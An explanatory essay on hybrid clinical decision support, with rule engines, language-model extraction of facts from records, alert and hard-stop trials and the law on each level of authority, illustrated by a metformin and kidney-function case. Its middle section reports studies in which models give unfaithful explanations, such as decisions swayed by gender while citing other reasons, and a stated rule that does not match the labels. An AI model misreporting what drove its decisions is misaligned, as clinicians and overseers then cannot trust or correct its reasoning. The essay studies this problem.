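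Cost is the weakest of these arguments for most hospitals. According to Simpson and colleagues, GPT-5.4 took two to five seconds per case and cost about 2 cents, while their engine took less than a millisecond and cost almost nothing. Two cents is trivial compared with the cost of a clinician's time, and a hospital using a hybrid system still pays for a model to read the record. MedDEx made 2 model calls per MedGUIDE question, while a single model made 1 and a system of several cooperating models made 20.7. The engine therefore saves money mainly when the alternative requires many model calls. These figures exclude the cost of writing and maintaining the rules.

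### When the model explains its own decision

Anyone can check an explanation of a rule engine's decision against the decision record, even if a language model wrote the explanation. When a language model makes the decision, the hospital can store the prompt, the answer and any written reasoning. But that reasoning is more text from the same model, and the hospital has no independent record of which facts led to the answer.

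In *RGDT-Bench*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined the reasoning models write when they apply rules and reach the right decision. They gave six open models 904 problems about policies, contracts, government rules and basketball transactions, and collected 16 responses per model to each problem. They compared the reasoning with a list of the rules, conditions and evidence that each decision required. In one example, two responses correctly reject a claim. One cites a missed deadline but doesn't account for a waiver that excused the delay. The other accounts for the waiver and rejects the claim because the policy doesn't cover it. A claimant given the first explanation might file a futile appeal based on the waiver.

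On average, 40.2% of the correct answers came with an incomplete justification. The rate ranged from 24.8% for the largest Qwen3.5 model tested to 76.7% for the smallest DeepSeek model, and the larger model did better in each of the three families. The average is probably too high, because the automatic check passed only 78.5% of the justifications that human reviewers considered complete. A response could also fail by leaving out a required condition, even if everything it stated was correct.

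Asking another model to find the gaps didn't work well. Zhao and colleagues tested 17 existing evaluators on correct answers, measuring how often each one ranked a complete justification above an incomplete one. Guessing would give 50%, and the best evaluator scored 57.7%. GPT-5.6 Sol, the newest OpenAI model in the test, scored 53.4%. A small model the researchers trained for the task scored 69.2%. None of these evaluators had the list of required grounds. With that list, a simple program could do the comparison once a model had extracted the claims from the text. A decision record can provide a similar reference for every decision an engine makes.

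A complete justification can still be unfaithful, meaning that it doesn't name what produced the answer. Researchers test for this by changing the input and seeing whether the answer changes as the explanation implies. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 which of two candidates was better qualified to be a nurse. It chose the woman 74% of the time, citing age, skills and personality but never gender. When they swapped the candidates' genders and changed nothing else, it chose the other candidate, who was now the woman, 70% of the time, and still never mentioned gender. On medical questions, three models that are now old, GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, sometimes gave misleading accounts of which evidence had influenced their answers.

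Larger models seem to explain their decisions more faithfully, at least up to a point. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) tested 75 models by inserting single words into questions. One question asked whether a man sweeping the ground near a building was outdoors. Calling the building "greyish" changed a model's answer from "can't tell" to "yes", but its explanation didn't mention the colour. A model could score well on a simple version of this test by repeating the whole question in every explanation, so the study checked whether explanations mentioned the words that changed the answer more often than the words that didn't. Larger and more capable models were more faithful on every measure. However, the questions were about common sense and gave the models no incentive to hide how they had decided.

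Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on subjects such as heart disease and diabetes. They asked a second model to predict how the first would answer a slightly different case, once with the first model's explanation and once without it. If $A$ is the accuracy of these predictions, the benefit of the explanation is:

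$$\text{gain} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}$$

For example, an explanation that raises accuracy from 70% to 80% removes a third of the errors, a gain of about 33%. The measured gains ranged from 11% to 37%. Models' explanations of their own answers helped more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer. This suggests that models have some information about how they decide.

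However, between about 5% and 15% of explanations led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should stay on course and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It stayed on course, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it swerved. Larger Qwen models gave more faithful explanations, but Mayne and colleagues found no clear trend with size among the proprietary models. They warn that measuring average faithfulness may not be enough where safety depends on the worst case.

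Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026), in *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, found a similar mismatch in Claude Opus 4.6. They gave it 20 sets of labelled points on a plane and asked it to label new points and state the rule it was using. It labelled most of the new points correctly in ten sets, but in four of those its stated rule didn't match the data. In the other ten, both the labels and the rule were wrong.

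Apart from *RGDT-Bench*, these experiments didn't ask models to apply a written rule. The task is easier when the metformin label is in the prompt, because the model can cite it. A clinician can also check the reason the model gives. If the patient's eGFR is 27, refusing metformin is justified even if the model had other reasons. An unfaithful explanation does more harm with later patients. Suppose the model refused partly because the patient was 82 but mentioned only the eGFR. The clinician would expect it to approve metformin for another 82-year-old with healthy kidneys, and it might not.

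### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Cynthia Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019) argues against relying on such explanations. It mainly criticises the practice of training a model that nobody can read and then building a second, simpler model to explain it. If the simpler model always agreed with the original, it could replace the original. Otherwise, some of its explanations are wrong, and a reader can't easily tell which.

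Rudin also disputed the belief that interpretable models are less accurate. With structured data, such as a person's age and number of previous offences, simple models often do about as well as complex ones. For example, a short list of rules based on age, sex and criminal history predicted new arrests about as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. Rudin suggested that for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should use a black box if an interpretable model performs equally well.

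This argument doesn't transfer perfectly to language models, because a model that explains its own answer isn't a separate approximation of itself, and Mayne and colleagues' results suggest that its explanations contain some inside information. But Rudin was writing about models that learn from data, where someone first has to find an interpretable model that works, whereas the regulator has already written the rule for metformin.

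The main reply is that accuracy matters more than a readable method. The philosopher Alex John London argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that doctors often rely on treatments they can't explain. They prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain. On this view, a hospital should judge a system by whether careful tests show that it works. If an opaque system saves more patients than a readable one, more patients will die if the hospital insists on the readable one. The argument is strong for tasks such as reading scans, where nobody can write down adequate rules. It is also compatible with Rudin's proposal, which applies only when the interpretable model performs as well as the opaque one.

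A language model can't apply the metformin label more accurately than a correct rule engine, but it might make better decisions than following the label would produce. The cutoffs at 30 and 45 are compromises, and a model that considered the whole record might choose better for a patient whose eGFR is 44. The studies by Lu and Simpson and their colleagues can't settle this, because they compared decisions with written rules, benchmark answers or clinicians' plans and didn't track patients' outcomes. To meet London's standard, a hospital would need a trial that measured patients' health, and the model would have to stay unchanged afterward.

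## Turning records and conversations into facts that rules can use

Suppose the metformin patient's record holds two kidney results, an eGFR of 52 from March 2026 and one of 27 from 1 December. A clinician orders the drug on 4 December, and the language model that reads the record picks the 52. The engine then runs the four metformin rules correctly. N1 doesn't fire because the March test is less than a year old, and N2 and N3 don't fire because 52 is above both kidney thresholds. P1 fires and returns "may start".

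The decision record would also look correct, because it would show a plausible value with a real date, and a replay would give the same answer. In effect, the language model determined that this patient could have the drug, although it is meant to have no role in that decision. A hospital that tested only the rules would never find the fault, and MedDEx's results with free-text input suggest how much damage incorrect facts can do.

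### From text to a typed value

The model first has to find the fact. In an example from *FHIR-AgentBench* (2025), a benchmark of questions about hospital data, a model searched for a patient's breathing rate under a standard code. The database used a different code, so the search returned nothing, and the model reported that no such observation existed, although the record held a rate of 21 breaths per minute. *ART* (2026), which analysed failures on another medical benchmark, describes models reporting "no recent potassium level found" for patients who had one. If the model failed to find a patient's eGFR, N1 would at least hold up the metformin order, but if it missed a penicillin allergy, the rules would allow the penicillin.

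When there are several values, the model has to choose one. According to *ART*, models didn't consistently select the most recent valid result, because they left the sorting instruction out of their database queries. This closely resembles the metformin error and is easy to fix when the results are in a database. Notes are harder because clinicians copy old text into new ones. *CARE* (2026) found that about a fifth of the sentences in the notes from 500 hospital admissions repeated something from earlier in the same admission. A note from 3 December might give the eGFR as 52 because someone pasted in an old paragraph, so the model needs the date of the blood sample rather than the date of the note.

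The number also needs a unit. A creatinine of 1.4 mg/dL equals about 124 micromoles per litre, and a rule written for one unit will give a badly wrong result if the number is in the other. It is safer for the model to copy the number and unit as written and let ordinary code convert them. The system in *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes* (Zhong, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses this design.

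A record can also mention a condition to deny it, or to describe somebody else. *Benchmarking large language models for clinical data extraction*, a study of Portuguese hospital notes, found that models did well on plainly stated conditions such as diabetes and worse on pain and family history. It also lists working out which words a negation covers, as in "no fever, cough or chest pain", as a difficulty. The phrase "no family history of cognitive impairment" contains a negation and a condition, but gives no information about whether the patient is cognitively impaired.

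That last example comes from the extraction instructions in *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction to prompt, model, and schema* (2026), which allow three answers to each yes-or-no question. "Yes" requires positive evidence, "no" requires an explicit denial, and the answer is "not documented" if the text doesn't address the question. In the sample answers in *EHR-RobustGym* (2026), an empty result for magnesium means only that the available record holds no value, and someone may still have done the test.

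Treating an unstated fact as "no" can change a score. One of Zhong and colleagues' test cases was a 47-year-old man who needed a HEART score, a 0-to-10 estimate of the risk of a serious heart problem in patients with chest pain. He had diabetes and high blood pressure and took atorvastatin, a cholesterol-lowering drug. The model recorded high cholesterol as false instead of inferring it from the drug. With two risk factors instead of three, he scored 4 instead of the reference answer, 5.

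*Unknown is not normal* (2026) proposes a way to handle such gaps. The model marks each fact as present, absent or unknown, code calculates the range of possible scores, and the system asks the clinician only about unknowns that could change the risk category. If the model had marked this man's cholesterol as unknown, his score would have been 4 or 5. Both count as moderate risk, so the system would not have asked about it. If his other items had added up to one point less, the range would have been 3 to 4, which crosses from low to moderate risk, and the system would have asked.

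### How accurately models extract facts

Published accuracy figures range from nearly perfect to too low to be useful. *Uncertainty-Aware Structured Data Extraction from Full CMR Reports via Distilled LLMs* (2026) reports 99.65% accuracy for a compact model trained specifically for heart MRI reports. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) tested 14 models on 1,664 questions about 183 patients. Larger models generally did better, but a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters got 91.1% right, while a reasoning model with 7 billion got 50.4%.

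The prompt also affects accuracy. In *Can Large Language Models Reliably Extract Physiology Index Values* (2026), OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS read measurements from Portuguese reports on coronary arteries. It got 86% of the values right with instructions alone and 73% when the researchers added worked examples. When they put implausible numbers in the examples, accuracy rose to 88%. The model had probably sometimes copied a realistic number from an example into its answer. In a hybrid system, the rules would then use another patient's result or an invented one.

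People make mistakes at this task too. *Large Language Models for Accurate Medical Chart Abstraction* (2026) tested 22 models on 2,416 reports of stroke and related procedures, and the best was about as accurate as junior medical students. In *Leveraging large language models to populate structured clinical case report forms*, a study of radiation oncology notes, a model matched the hospital's existing data 83.8% of the time, but about 7.5% of the existing data was wrong, so some of the model's apparent errors may have been correct. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) found a worse problem in two public collections of consultations. All 98 reference notes differed materially from the transcripts of their consultations, with an average of about 11 discrepancies per note in one collection and about 7 in the other.

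Most of these studies used open models that a hospital could run itself, and the strongest models of late 2026 would probably do better. But accuracy per fact overstates how often a decision has all the facts it needs. If a decision uses $k$ facts and the model gets each right with probability $p$, independently of the others, then:

$$P(\text{all facts right}) = p^k$$

Zhong and colleagues' model extracted 97.5% of values correctly. Their calculators use about six facts each, so the formula predicts at least one extraction error in about 14% of cases. In practice, extraction errors led to a wrong final answer in 80 of 1,100 cases, or about 7%. The formula overestimates failures here, probably because errors cluster in difficult notes and some don't affect the result.

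### Passing values to a calculator

A model that reads every value correctly can still get the arithmetic wrong, so many systems pass the values to ordinary code. In *Large language model agents can use tools to perform clinical calculations*, GPT-based models answered 64% of questions incorrectly without help and 4.8% with calculators written for each task. For Llama models, the error rate fell from 88% to 16%. *AgentMD* reports a similar gain on risk prediction, from 40.9% accuracy for GPT-4 alone to 87.7% for a system that chose and ran coded calculators.

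These gains partly reflect how weak older models were at arithmetic. Zhong and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to write 55 calculators as Python programs, and a small Qwen3 model to read each note and fill in the values. This combination answered 86.7% of questions correctly, compared with 69.5% when a fine-tuned version of the same small model answered directly. In a separate study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 86.2% by writing and running its own code for each case. The stronger reason to use fixed calculators is that someone can test each one before any patient depends on it.

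The calculators still need testing. Of the 146 wrong answers in Zhong and colleagues' best run, 66 came from the calculators. One program, which converts doses between steroids, checked for "cortisone" before "hydrocortisone". Since the longer name contains the shorter one, the program treated hydrocortisone as cortisone and returned 4.89 mg of dexamethasone instead of 6.03 mg. GPT-5.5 had checked each program against eight random examples, which is too few to cover every drug name.

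Calculators in established benchmarks also contain errors. *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (2026) documents more than 20 in the official code of MedCalc-Bench, a corrected version of which Zhong and colleagues used. They include wrong coefficients in CKD-EPI, a standard formula for eGFR. If a hospital used such code to supply the metformin rules, the eGFR could be wrong even if the model had read the creatinine, age and sex correctly.

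### Records that were already incomplete

Rules failed because of missing facts long before language models. Many rules depend on the problem list, the coded list of a patient's diagnoses. *A multi-site randomized trial of a clinical decision support intervention* (Wright, Schreiber and colleagues, 2023) cites the team's earlier finding that these lists in one US hospital network were 61.9% complete for diabetes and 4.7% complete for renal insufficiency or failure. A metformin rule that checked those lists for kidney disease, instead of checking the eGFR, would have missed nearly every patient for whom it should have stopped the drug. P1 would also have failed to fire for many patients with diabetes. Across ten institutions, completeness for diabetes ranged from 60.2% to 99.4%, so a rule that works in one hospital can fail in another.

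Other data can fill some of the gaps. For example, a patient who takes metformin and has an HbA1c (a measure of average blood sugar) of 9.2% very probably has diabetes. Wright and colleagues wrote rules of this kind for 12 heart, lung and blood diseases and tested them at four healthcare systems. Clinicians who saw a prompt added the missing diagnosis 22.1% of the time, compared with 2.3% for those who saw none. Even with prompts, most of the gaps remained. Quality of care didn't improve at the one site where the researchers measured it.

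Allergy lists have similar gaps. Bakor and Ramírez (2026), in *Discrepancies and Quality of Medication Allergy Documentation*, compared the hospital and primary care records of 223 patients in Madrid. Ninety-four patients had the allergy recorded only in the hospital system, and 36 only in the primary care system. Another 88 had entries in both, but for 12 of them the systems listed entirely different drugs. One patient's amoxicillin allergy was missing from the electronic record, so no alert appeared, and the patient went into anaphylactic shock after receiving the drug.

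The remaining five patients had allergies that appeared only in free text, which an ordinary allergy rule can't use. The best argument for using a language model to read notes is that it could find those five. It couldn't have helped the patient with the amoxicillin allergy unless someone had mentioned the allergy in a note.

### SymptomWise and PRISM

Two recent systems confine the language model to reading and conversation. In *SymptomWise* (Henry, Byrne and colleagues, 2026), a model extracts symptoms from free text, and software matches each one to the closest entry in a list that experts maintain. A deterministic program then ranks the possible diagnoses, and a model may explain the ranking. The researchers tested the system on 42 written child neurology cases, using the consensus of four neurologists as the reference. It ranked the consensus diagnosis first in 30 cases and in its top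 five in 37.

Henry and colleagues don't report the extraction step's accuracy separately or compare the system with a language model working alone, so the test can't show whether dividing the work helped. The program represents each symptom as 1 for present or 0 for absent, which leaves no value for a symptom that nobody mentioned. This matters because the program counts the absence of an expected symptom as evidence against a disease. The ranking formula is supposed to be open to inspection, but it is proprietary, so outsiders can't inspect it.

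*PRISM*, by Ahuja, Agarwal and colleagues, describes a system for questioning patients with abdominal pain before they see a doctor. Specialists in New Delhi wrote its fixed set of 17 questions. One small model rephrases each question to sound friendlier, and another converts the patient's reply into keywords from a closed list. Fixed rules then score 29 diagnoses by how many of their criteria the keywords meet.

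The researchers tested PRISM on 20 simulated patients, with 322 questions and answers. Extraction was nearly perfect, with an F1 score (a combined measure of missed and wrongly added keywords) of 0.99. The expected diagnosis was in the top five for 16 patients, compared with 13 for the best language models working alone. With only 20 patients, a difference of three could easily be chance. The comparison was also uneven, because the models working alone had the list of diagnoses but not the rules. PRISM's score rises to 20 out of 20 if tied diagnoses share a rank, but the first five ranks can then hold more than five diagnoses, and they hold ten in the paper's illustration.

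PRISM's handling of failed extractions is more worrying, because the program returns an empty list, just as it does when a reply contains no keywords. One of the early questions asks about danger signs such as trouble breathing, and a positive answer sends the patient to the emergency department. Unless another part of the system catches the failure, a patient who reports trouble breathing could continue through the ordinary questions. A separate "extraction failed" value would prevent this.

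### Which safeguards would catch the old result

The simplest safeguard is a fixed set of permitted values. PRISM rejects any keyword that isn't on its list. Zhong and colleagues found that accuracy fell by 7.6 points when they removed the field definitions and worked examples from the extraction prompt. A list of permitted values wouldn't catch the metformin error, because 52 is a valid eGFR.

Another option is to have the model quote its source so that a person can check each value. *Cutting chart-review time and improving database accuracy in inflammatory bowel disease* (Neuse, Janssen and colleagues, 2026) describes a screen that shows each extracted value beside the passage it came from. Three doctors and a medical student each reviewed ten patients' charts by hand and ten by correcting the model's output. Accuracy was 68% by hand and 89% with the model, and the median time per patient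 fell from 9.4 to 3.6 minutes. The model alone scored 69.3% on a slightly different set of variables, which suggests that the human corrections improved accuracy. However, the study had only four participants, and they were filling in a research database rather than prescribing for waiting patients.

Quoting the passage that gives the eGFR as 52 would prove that the value is in the record, but not that it is the latest one there. A second model might also miss a newer value, since *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* found that model checkers are much better at catching added facts than missing ones. Asking the clinician to confirm the value could work if the screen shows the March date prominently. Some designs save time by asking only when the model's confidence is low, but here it could be very high because the text states the value clearly.

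The system can also refuse to decide when a required fact is missing, as N1 does. For prohibitions this is usually the right default, and an empty allergy list should count as "unknown" until someone records "no known allergies". But where problem lists are as incomplete as those in Wright and colleagues' network, requiring a coded diabetes diagnosis would delay metformin for many patients who should get it. The system also has to detect that a fact is missing before it can refuse, and in the metformin case every field has a value.

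The best protection for the eGFR is to retrieve it without the language model. Laboratory results usually reach the hospital as structured data, and a database query sorted by sample date would return the 27 every time. Where a result exists only in notes, the model could extract every eGFR with its date, and code could then choose which one to use. Another rule could compare the results from the past year and, if two fall on different sides of a threshold, show the clinician both.

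## How much power the rules are given, from advice to automatic action

Suppose the engine has the right kidney result, an eGFR of 27, and returns "do not start". The hospital still has to decide what happens to the clinician's order. Most designs use one of five levels of authority:

| Level | What the system does | What the clinician can do |
|---|---|---|
| Inform | Shows the eGFR and the rule beside the metformin order | Ignore it |
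| Interrupt | Opens a warning over the order screen | Dismiss it with a click |
| Demand a reason | Opens a warning that asks why the patient needs the drug | Give a reason and go ahead |
| Block | Refuses the order (a hard stop) | Choose another drug, or ask someone who can lift the block |
| Act | Cancels an existing metformin prescription when the result arrives | Restore the prescription afterwards |

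A hospital can decide how much power to give each rule. It might block metformin orders for patients with an eGFR below 30 and only ask the prescriber for a reason when the eGFR is between 30 and 45, where the label is less strict.

*From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026) proposes a different five-level scale, which runs from providing information to managing care autonomously. The scale has two important boundaries, the first where software begins to prepare orders that a clinician must approve one by one, and the second where it begins to carry out orders without approval for each case. A hard stop carries out nothing but restricts the clinician more than a prepared order does, so it has no obvious place on this scale.

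### What advice achieves

In *Computerised clinical decision support systems and absolute improvements in care*, Kwan, Lo and colleagues (2020) combined 122 controlled trials covering about 1.2 million patients. The trials tested on-screen tools that encourage clinicians to follow recommended care. On average, the tools raised the share of patients who received that care by 5.8 percentage points. In the median comparison group, 39.4% of patients received it, so a typical tool would raise that to about 45%. A quarter of the trials reported gains of 10 points or more, but the researchers could not explain most of the variation between trials.

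Patients' health improved much less. Thirty trials reported results such as whether patients reached a target blood pressure, and the median gain was 0.3 points. This may be partly because some recommended care, such as better documentation, is only weakly linked to health.

The analysis also gives some evidence on levels of authority. Tools that made clinicians record a reason for not following the advice gained 4.8 points more than other tools. Tools that let clinicians carry out the recommended action from the same screen gained 4.4 points more. Interrupting the clinician added 3.2 points, but chance could explain that difference.

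These figures are weak evidence for choosing one level over another. They compare different trials, so the hospitals and the recommended care also differed. Kwan and colleagues tested 18 features of the tools, and about one would look significant by chance even if none mattered. None of the three features above remained in their final model, which considered several features together.

Alerts also limit what a better algorithm can achieve because, as Kwan and colleagues point out, the system still depends on how clinicians respond to them. More accurate alerts might persuade more clinicians to act, but a hospital would have to test that.

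### An alert that may have done harm

Acute kidney injury is a sudden loss of kidney function that hospital staff often miss. Wilson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury*, tested a pop-up alert for it. Software at six US hospitals identified 6,030 patients with the condition from changes in their creatinine and randomly assigned each to the alert or to usual care. The alert appeared when a clinician opened the patient's record. It linked to a set of suggested tests but made no recommendation specific to the patient.

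The alert changed care slightly. Clinicians ordered intravenous fluids for 38.4% of patients in the alert group and 34.8% in the usual-care group, and they recorded the diagnosis more often in the alert group. Outcomes did not improve. Within 14 days, 21.3% of the alert group and 20.9% of the usual-care group had died, received dialysis or developed more severe kidney injury.

At the two non-teaching hospitals, however, 15.6% of patients in the alert group died within 14 days, compared with 8.6% in the usual-care group. The researchers found that extra fluids, the type of clinician who saw the alert and the number of other alerts did not explain the difference. They suggest that the pop-up may have distracted staff from more important work or led them to intervene unnecessarily. Larger hospitals may also have had better safeguards against mistakes such as wrong doses.

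It's hard to know how seriously to take this result. Wilson and colleagues had planned to compare the six hospitals, but they divided them into teaching and non-teaching only after seeing the data, and the finding is based on 92 deaths. If the effect were as large as it looks, the pop-up would have caused about one extra death for every 14 patients, which seems implausible for a message that changed treatment so little. However, the death rate under usual care matched the rate at the same hospitals two years earlier, so an unusually low death rate in the comparison group doesn't explain the gap. The researchers consider chance an unlikely explanation but call the result hypothesis-generating.

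The trial still undermines the assumption that alerts can't harm patients. The researchers did not need consent from patients, partly because an alert seemed unlikely to affect the patients' welfare.

Studies without random assignment can make a hospital too confident in alerts. *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* reports that seven of ten non-randomised studies of kidney-injury alerts found better patient outcomes, while three randomised trials found less benefit and possible harm in some groups. A meta-analysis, *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury*, concluded that the alerts probably don't reduce the risk of death by as much as 10%. It found that they might slow the disease, though the evidence was uncertain. Patients in the alert groups also received more dialysis.

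A more specific alert did better. *A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts* (Wilson, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2023) studied alerts for patients with kidney injury who were taking drugs that could make it worse. The trial had more than 5,000 participants, and clinicians who saw the alert stopped more of these drugs (Zoler, *EHR alerts flag acute kidney injury and avert progression*). Outcomes improved in one subgroup. The metformin rule resembles this alert more than the earlier one because it is an instruction not to start a particular drug.

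### Blocking the order

If clinicians ignore advice, a rule can be given the power to block the order. In 2010, Brian Strom and colleagues published a randomised trial of such a block, *Unintended Effects of a Computerized Physician Order Entry Nearly Hard-Stop Alert to Prevent a Drug Interaction*. The rule covered warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that can cause serious bleeding by strengthening warfarin's effect. The researchers assigned 1,981 clinicians at two Philadelphia hospitals either to a near-total block on prescribing the two drugs together or to usual practice.

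The block had a large effect on prescribing. Clinicians did not reorder the drug within ten minutes in 57.2% of 194 cases in the blocked group, compared with 13.5% of 148 cases in the control group. But the researchers ended the trial early because the block had delayed treatment for four patients who needed it immediately, two with the antibiotic and two with warfarin.

The trial's main result was about orders, so it can't show how much bleeding the block prevented or whether that outweighed the delays. It does show that a block based on a real danger can still harm a patient who is in more danger without the drug. A block is easier to justify for metformin, because a patient with diabetes can usually wait a day for a pharmacist to review the order. A patient who needs an antibiotic for a severe infection may not be able to wait that long.

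*Physicians’ responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides* (Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues, 2015) describes how Hokkaido University Hospital in Japan blocked certain drug orders but let doctors override the block. When a doctor ordered two drugs that their official product information said not to combine, the system refused the order. To override it, the doctor had to contact a hospital pharmacist for a password, which changed daily, and then select a reason for going ahead.

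The system logged 1,449 of these alerts over a year and about 269,000 prescriptions. Many came from repeated attempts at the same order, and the researchers reduced them to 170 distinct cases. Doctors cancelled the order in 59 cases and obtained the password in the other 111 (65.3%). The most common combination they insisted on was a statin with a fibrate, both of which lower blood fats.

The researchers found no record of harm from an interaction among the patients whose doctors overrode the block. That is reassuring, but with only 111 cases, the true rate of harm could still be almost 3%. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the password prevented injuries. The required reasons also revealed little, because nearly all the doctors selected "others". A hospital that wants to learn from overrides would need better options on that menu, or a pharmacist to write down what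 the doctor said.

The rules may also have been too broad. Nasuhara and colleagues' hospital took them from product information, and a doctor who insists on a combination after speaking to a pharmacist may have a good reason. If most blocked orders go ahead anyway, the hospital should consider whether the rule should block orders or only trigger a warning.

Emily Powers and colleagues' 2018 systematic review, *Efficacy and Unintended Consequences of Hard-Stop Alerts in Electronic Health Record Systems*, found that most studies reported improvements from hard stops, but some studies also found that clinicians avoided the blocked part of the system or that patients waited longer for care.

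### Instructions that clinicians followed

The best evidence for giving rules a large role comes from a system that didn't block any actions. In the 1980s, Alan Morris and colleagues in Salt Lake City began writing computer protocols for ventilators, the machines that breathe for patients who can't, originally so that patients in both groups of a clinical trial would receive consistent care. A protocol took measurements such as the oxygen level in the blood and returned a precise next step, such as a new ventilator setting.

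Thomas East, Morris and colleagues tested these protocols in 200 patients with acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe form of lung failure, at ten US medical centres. They reported the results in 1999 in *Efficacy of Computerized Decision Support for Mechanical Ventilation*. The computer produced 38,546 instructions, and staff followed 94% of them. Survival was about the same with or without the protocols, but patients treated with them had less organ dysfunction and less lung damage from overstretching.

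Staff could decline any instruction, so the ventilator protocol was still advice. They followed it far more often than the Hokkaido doctors accepted a block, probably because the protocol helped with a decision that staff had to make many times a day anyway, while accepting an interaction alert means changing a decision the doctor has already made. The ventilator staff were also taking part in a trial, which may have made them more willing to follow the computer.

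A hospital could apply the same idea by running the rules before the clinician chooses a drug. The screen could then list the diabetes drugs that suit a patient with an eGFR of 27, instead of rejecting metformin after the clinician has chosen it. This would take many more rules than the four in the example, and the rules for each listed drug would need as much care as the rule prohibiting metformin.

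A system that acts on its own has more power than one whose instructions a person must accept. Utah has been preparing to try this for repeat prescriptions, using an AI system from the company Doctronic. According to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a physician would check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. The system would then prescribe on its own, and physicians would review a random sample of about 10%.

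The pilot had not reached that point by early November 2026, when a licensed practitioner still authorised every request (Tanner, 2026, *States split on regulating AI in medicine*). In April, Utah's medical licensing board had recommended suspending the programme, arguing that a renewal requires a fresh assessment of the patient. For example, a metformin prescription that was safe last year may be dangerous now if the patient's kidneys have deteriorated. The state has nevertheless approved three more pilots that could eventually provide care plans and drugs without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*).

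### Rules that restrain a language model

Rules can also restrain software. For example, a rule engine can veto a metformin order that a language model drafted. Unlike a doctor, the model can't tire of warnings or dismiss them, so a hard stop works more reliably on it, provided it has no other way to place the order.

In some designs, the rules are only instructions to the model. *Large Language Model–Based Clinical Decision Support for Antibiotic Selection and Dose Recommendation* (Zhang, Li and colleagues) describes a system for hospital patients with pneumonia. The prompt contained rules written by clinicians, relevant guideline passages and the treatment of five similar patients. The researchers compared the model's recommendations with the treatments two respiratory physicians had settled on after reviewing each case.

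With DeepSeek-V3, the complete system scored 0.754 out of 1 for choosing the right drugs and doses. The score fell to 0.647 without the rules and to 0.595 without the examples of similar patients. The model alone scored 0.408. The rules seem to have helped, though less than the examples did, and with only 70 test patients, some of the difference could be due to chance.

Physicians then reviewed 45 of the system's errors and judged two potentially unsafe. In both, the model had not adequately accounted for the patient's liver or kidney function, although the prompt included rules for doing so. A stronger model than those in the study would probably follow such rules more reliably, but rules in a prompt can still only influence what the model produces. Because the system already had the laboratory results, a rule engine could have checked the finished prescription against them and rejected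 it if it broke a rule.

The second kind of rule depends on the accuracy of its test. *Medi-Gemma*, the wound care assistant with fixed safety rules, checks text for specific words and phrases. If a response contains a banned phrase, such as an unauthorised dosing instruction, a filter replaces it with a safety alert. A dangerous instruction in different words could get through. The rules that set the risk level could raise false alarms. A simple match on "crepitus" (a crackling under the skin that can indicate a deadly infection) would also match "no crepitus".

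The system also enters 0.0 for missing wound measurements so that its dashboard can display them. Any rule that used these values would treat an unexamined wound as one with no dead tissue. *Medi-Gemma* reports no error rates, and the developers tested the system on de-identified records and simulated tasks, not in a working hospital.

If the engine checked the finished order as typed facts, the model's wording would not affect the result. For metformin, the engine would receive the drug, the dose and the eGFR from the laboratory database.

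A veto applies only to actions the model proposes, so it can't catch omissions. If the model fails to recommend an antibiotic for a patient with pneumonia, there is no order to reject. The hospital would need a different kind of rule that checks whether every patient with pneumonia has an antibiotic order within a certain time.

A model that keeps retrying may also end up proposing a poor treatment that no rule forbids. Limiting its attempts helps, but someone has to take over when it reaches the limit. Otherwise the patient waits, as the four patients in Strom's trial did.

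### How the law treats each level

In the United States, software's level of authority affects whether the FDA regulates it as a medical device. Federal law exempts some decision support for health professionals if they can independently review the basis for each recommendation and don't have to rely mainly on the software. The FDA's January 2026 guidance on applying this test relaxes an earlier position. The agency does not intend to enforce the device requirements on software that gives a single recommendation, as long as only one option is clinically appropriate and the software passes the rest of the test.

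An advisory metformin rule should pass this test if the screen shows the eGFR, its date and the threshold from the label. A language model that read the whole record and returned "do not start" would be less likely to pass, because the clinician couldn't easily check how it reached that answer. A hard stop also fits the exemption poorly, because the exemption is for software that supports a professional's decision, and a hard stop prevents the clinician from acting on a different judgment.

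The EU's AI Act excludes systems that run purely on human-written rules, however much power those rules have. A hospital could therefore run a hard stop based on such rules outside the Act, while a hybrid of rules and a learned model would fall within it even if it only gave advice. The hard stop could still count as a medical device under separate EU law. If the Act classes a hybrid as high-risk, Article 14 requires a design that lets the people overseeing it disregard, override or reverse its output, so a hybrid with a hard stop would need some way around the block.

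Utah's proposal deals most directly with when a system may act. *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026) summarises the draft language, which the state's AI office posted on 24 November 2026 for the 2027 legislative session. An "assistive" system takes no clinical action until a licensed provider decides. A "directive" system may act before a provider has looked at the case if it follows a pre-approved protocol. An "integrated autonomous" system diagnoses, treats or prescribes with no meaningful check by a provider. Directive and autonomous systems could operate only under a temporary agreement with the state, which subjects the company to regular audits.

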